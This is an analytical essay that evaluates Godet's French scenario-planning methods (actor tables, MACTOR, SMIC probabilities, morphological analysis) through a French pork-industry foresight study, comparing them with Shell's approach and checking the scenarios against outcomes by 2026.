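In Godet's own method, a study of the actors comes between the key variables and the scenarios. In the 1983 text, Godet has the group draw up a square table with the same actors along both sides. Each diagonal cell lists an actor's aims, and every other cell lists the means one actor has to influence another.

Godet's example is air transport around Paris. The table shows several likely conflicts, with different alliances in each. The airport authority might side with the airlines to press manufacturers for planes that suit their needs better. It might also side with the manufacturers to press the airlines into buying quieter planes, by charging noisy planes more or banning them at night. Residents want protection from the airport, which needs room to grow. A list of variables might include "aircraft noise" but would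 not show who could force whom to reduce it.

Godet later turned this table into a calculation called MACTOR. The group lists the actors' objectives and records whether each actor is for an objective (+1), against it (−1) or neutral (0). Multiplying two actors' positions on an objective gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The positions below are invented.

| | New barns in the West | Higher farm prices | Straw for all pigs |
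|---|---|---|---|
| Farm cooperatives | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Residents' groups | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Supermarkets | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The cooperatives and residents disagree on two objectives and agree on none. The supermarkets agree with the cooperatives about barns and with the residents about straw, so they are the likely brokers of any deal. MACTOR also accounts for each actor's power over the others, so that agreement between two weak actors does not look like a winning coalition.

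The pork scenarios would have benefited from this step. In "Regional magnet/Compromise", the industry reaches an agreement with society after standards become stricter, and consumers accept higher prices. The scenario leaves out who gave way and why, although the path to this future depends mainly on such choices.

The combining step is called morphological analysis. *Scenario building*, a guide from the French foresight organisation Futuribles, explains that the method explores a system's possible futures by combining hypotheses about its components, and that it was first used for technological innovation. The pork team's 16 combinations are a small example.

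The last of the three tools, SMIC, which Godet and Duperrin published in 1974, assigns probabilities to the combinations. A team chooses a few hypotheses, each of which will either come true or not by a given date, so *n* hypotheses give 2<sup>*n*</sup> end states. The team then asks experts how likely each hypothesis is on its own, and how likely it would be if each of the others did or did not come true.

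People's answers rarely fit together. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that pig farms automate and a 50% chance that the jobs become attractive. She adds that attractive jobs have a 70% chance if farms automate and a 40% chance if they don't. Those figures imply

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58,

which contradicts her 50%. SMIC looks for the consistent set of probabilities closest to what she said. If she simply accepted 58%, the four end states would have these probabilities:

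| | Attractive jobs | Unattractive jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Farms automate | 42% | 18% |
| Farms do not automate | 16% | 24% |

Asking the experts the same questions about all four key variables would produce a ranking of the 16 pork combinations. Combinations the experts thought impossible would get a probability near zero, and readers could see how many experts agreed. This would be more transparent than having three researchers remove half the combinations and explain only one of their reasons.

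For example, a 1977 SMIC survey on nuclear power drew replies from nearly 90 experts from 30 countries. It used five hypotheses, on nuclear power, protest against it, new energy sources, oil and economic growth. These gave 32 combinations, and the 15 most probable accounted for almost 80% of the total probability. The experts' lowest-ranked combination was strong economic growth without nuclear power, oil or new energy sources.

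The survey also shows that consistent probabilities can still be wrong. The experts thought that nuclear power would probably be the world's leading energy source by 2000, but it supplied well under a tenth of primary energy that year. SMIC removes contradictions between an expert's answers, but it cannot correct an outlook that most of the experts share.

Godet answers that the accuracy of the replies matters less than knowing which image of the future each group holds, because people act on those images. In a 1975 survey, experts close to the American government and the oil companies thought OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, was unlikely to break up by 1990, while experts from OPEC countries often thought a break-up probable. An actor that feels weak would find it very useful to learn that its opponents think it strong. This is a convincing reason to ask the questions, though a simple table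 of answers by group would have shown the same thing without the calculation.

The pork team's published scenarios use only the combining step, with no table of actors' strategies and no probabilities. The team could have gathered both by email, since Godet reports that SMIC surveys went out by post and that 25% to 30% of recipients returned them.

### Whether the scenarios were new

Chaib and colleagues write that the adapted version, like the classic one, generates "totally unexpected scenarios".

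The claim is plausible in principle. One interviewee may talk about robots and another about small local farms, and researchers who use the table of combinations have to consider both together. The scenario "A two-faced value-chain" may have arisen this way, since it puts robots in the West and small farms everywhere else.

But the team does not report asking the participants whether any of the six scenarios surprised them. It could also have searched the 21 cognitive maps to see whether any source already contained all four modalities of a scenario. Two of the modern scenarios have clear precedents in the 1983 study. Chaib and colleagues match one with slow growth and the other with "other development". They also find the new scenarios more moderate than the old ones, which fits poorly with the claim that the method reveals unexpected breaks.

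The researchers suggest that the old scenarios were more radical because organisations with their own agendas produced them, while very different stakeholders contributed to the new ones. Their removal of half of the 16 combinations before describing any of them may have had a larger effect, because surprising futures are likely to look incompatible at first sight.

The one exclusion they explain, for example, is a future with public rejection, little new technology and attractive jobs, which they found hard to justify. But if the public turned against intensive farms, people could start small ones, with pigs on straw and direct sales to customers. These farms would need few robots, and some people would much rather work on them than in a large indoor unit. This future is at least as coherent as Stop in the West, and the leaders of an intensive industry would be unlikely to think of it.

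A better procedure would have been to write a paragraph about each of the 16 combinations before removing any, and to let the interviewees say which were impossible. That would have taken a few days and might have restored part of the discussion that the pandemic prevented.

### Who owns the result

When the team dropped the group sessions, it also gave up the shared vision of the future it had hoped for. Chaib and colleagues thought such a vision would have been especially useful to the pork industry because a 2018 French law on food and farming had created a need for a new collective plan.

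According to Futuribles, practitioners generally accept that people are more likely to make scenarios their own if they help to develop them. Once the six scenarios had been built, the pork stakeholders were to choose two for the researchers to develop with statistics and maps. This gave them some influence, but it did not require them to defend or change their view of the industry in front of a competitor. A retailer and a farmer could choose the same scenario for opposite reasons without knowing it.

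### The Shell school

The best-known alternative comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack and others developed scenarios in the 1970s. In its most common form today, a group lists the forces that could shape its future and rates each for importance and uncertainty. The group then takes the two forces that score highest on both and combines two possible outcomes of each, which gives four scenarios. Forces that are important but fairly predictable, such as the ageing of today's farmers, go into all four.

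*Scenario Planning Evolution in Two Parallel Paths* (Ghazinoory, Golkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the history and vocabulary of the Shell and French schools. The Shell school developed inside a company, with top management's support, and aimed to change how managers saw the world. Wack considered this a philosophical task more than a technical one. The French school grew out of public planning and usually lacked comparable political support. It relied on structured methods that Godet thought any organisation could use, whereas Shell's planners denied that a single method could exist.

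The two schools also treat probability differently. Shell's planners tend to give their scenarios equal weight because the main uncertainties are too deep to measure, while the French school tries to estimate which futures are more likely. Shell gives sudden, improbable events a central place, but the French school considers relying on them a flaw in planning. The pork study suffered from such an event when Russia invaded Ukraine.

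The most important difference for the pork study is that the ranking does not measure uncertainty. A variable can have many links and still change slowly and predictably, as the structure of the pork industry probably does, at least over three to five years. Chaib and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from a key variable's above-average influence and dependence that nobody can anticipate which way it will move. A Shell-style group would have called the industry's structure important but fairly certain and kept it the same in every scenario. The group might have chosen public acceptance and the price of feed as its two axes instead.

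Under Shell's rule, the group judges importance directly, so it may overlook a variable that matters only through its effect on other variables. MICMAC was designed to prevent this mistake. Two axes are also very few for a whole industry. A team could easily combine the approaches by using structural analysis to shorten the list, then asking people how uncertain each remaining variable is.

Ghazinoory and colleagues base their comparison on the schools' own writings, mostly from 1970 to 2000, so it is good evidence of what each school set out to do. It does not test whose scenarios led to better decisions. They note that both schools insist on participation and present scenarios as an aid to strategy.

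### The charge of heaviness

Critics often complain that the French method is heavy and formal. The pork study partly supports this, since it took a year to produce six short scenarios. The calculations can also make the result look more precise than it is, because the researchers still had to judge which combinations made sense and write most of the story themselves.

Godet concedes much of this. In 2010 he wrote that futurists had "overdone scenarios and underdone projects" since the early 1990s, and that he was partly to blame because he had helped spread the methods. He recommended simple tools, including morphological analysis and workshops. He also described the opposite mistakes of ignoring a tool that suits the problem and applying a tool to every problem because one has it.

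This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help a team tell which problems suit the method. Godet's preference for projects is a better guide. A group that knows what decision it faces can start there and ask which uncertainties could change it. The full method makes more sense when the members disagree about what the problem is, because the matrix gives them a reason to discuss the whole system.

The pork team was closer to the first situation, since it already had a question about screening tests. In a two-day workshop, the team could have asked what would make such tests too slow, too expensive or useless for a slaughterhouse, and built scenarios around the answers. This might have produced a similar set of scenarios for much less work, though the team would have had to try both methods to know how similar.

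### Evidence of use and of usefulness

By 1983 Godet could list 26 fields in which the scenario method had been applied, from petrochemicals and the French post office to the ski slopes of the Trois Vallées. His count of successful studies, however, has no comparison group. Scenario planning later became a permanent activity at the electricity company EDF. According to *Scenarios to challenge strategic paradigms*, EDF was among its main users worldwide in the 1990s and had a foresight unit of ten full-time executives.

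A company that pays ten people to work on scenarios for years presumably finds the work worthwhile, and this is better evidence than a single satisfied client, although large organisations also keep planning units out of habit or for prestige. To show that scenarios changed a decision, researchers would need a record of what managers intended beforehand, what they did afterwards, and preferably what similar managers did without scenarios. Interviews after the event are much weaker evidence, because people easily convince themselves that they saw a change coming.

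Godet asks what use a forecast is "if it does not change policies", recalling that people had long predicted the financial crash of 2008 and nobody avoided it. By that demanding standard, the record of foresight in the pork sector is discouraging. Chaib and colleagues are frustrated to find the same problems 40 years after the Breton study, and conclude that a collective foresight exercise is not enough to improve things significantly or to raise awareness among stakeholders.

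That conclusion is candid, but there is little evidence for it. Foresight did not solve the recruitment problem, but it may still have had an effect. Recruitment may have remained difficult because pig farming is hard work and farms have become expensive, whether or not anyone read the study in 1983. It might also have become even worse without the study.

The team has continued this work in *Designing prospective scenarios at the scale of a value chain* (Chaib, Macombe and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in a book on combining qualitative and quantitative data for decisions in the food industry. The most useful follow-up would be to ask the partners in the SENTINEL project, in a handful of interviews, whether the scenarios changed the design of any test or the choice of where to introduce it.

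### The pork scenarios five years later

The interviews took place in 2021 and looked three to five years ahead, so by the end of 2026 the horizon has largely passed. Output is the easiest item to check, because the scenarios differ on it and the French farm ministry's statistical service, Agreste, publishes slaughter figures every month. Output falls gradually in "Business as usual", collapses in "Stop in the West", and is stable or slightly higher in the other four scenarios.

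French pig slaughter fell in both 2022 and 2023, in line with the business-as-usual scenario. A fair comparison should cover the whole period, since a fall followed by a recovery would fit the stable scenarios almost as well, and annual totals for 2026 will not be complete until early 2027. Production costs were volatile, as in the business-as-usual scenario, but feed prices jumped far more abruptly in 2022 than its description suggests. It is harder to say whether pork remained affordable, since food prices in France rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and the team did not state what price would count as unaffordable.

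Even a close match would be weak evidence that the method works. The business-as-usual scenario continues the trends of 2021, so an analyst could have made much the same forecast by extending the trend in past output. The war in Ukraine also raised feed prices, which may have reduced output more than poor recruitment or the industry's image did. If so, the scenario would have predicted the fall in output without identifying its main cause.

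A mismatch would prove equally little. The team gave no probabilities for its six scenarios, which range from a fall in output to a slight rise, so almost any outcome would resemble one of them. A stronger test would check the links that the scenarios share, such as whether areas where pig farms modernised found it easier to recruit workers, or whether public opposition led farmers to build elsewhere. If those links failed to appear in many regions or industries, there would be good reason to doubt the rankings built on them.
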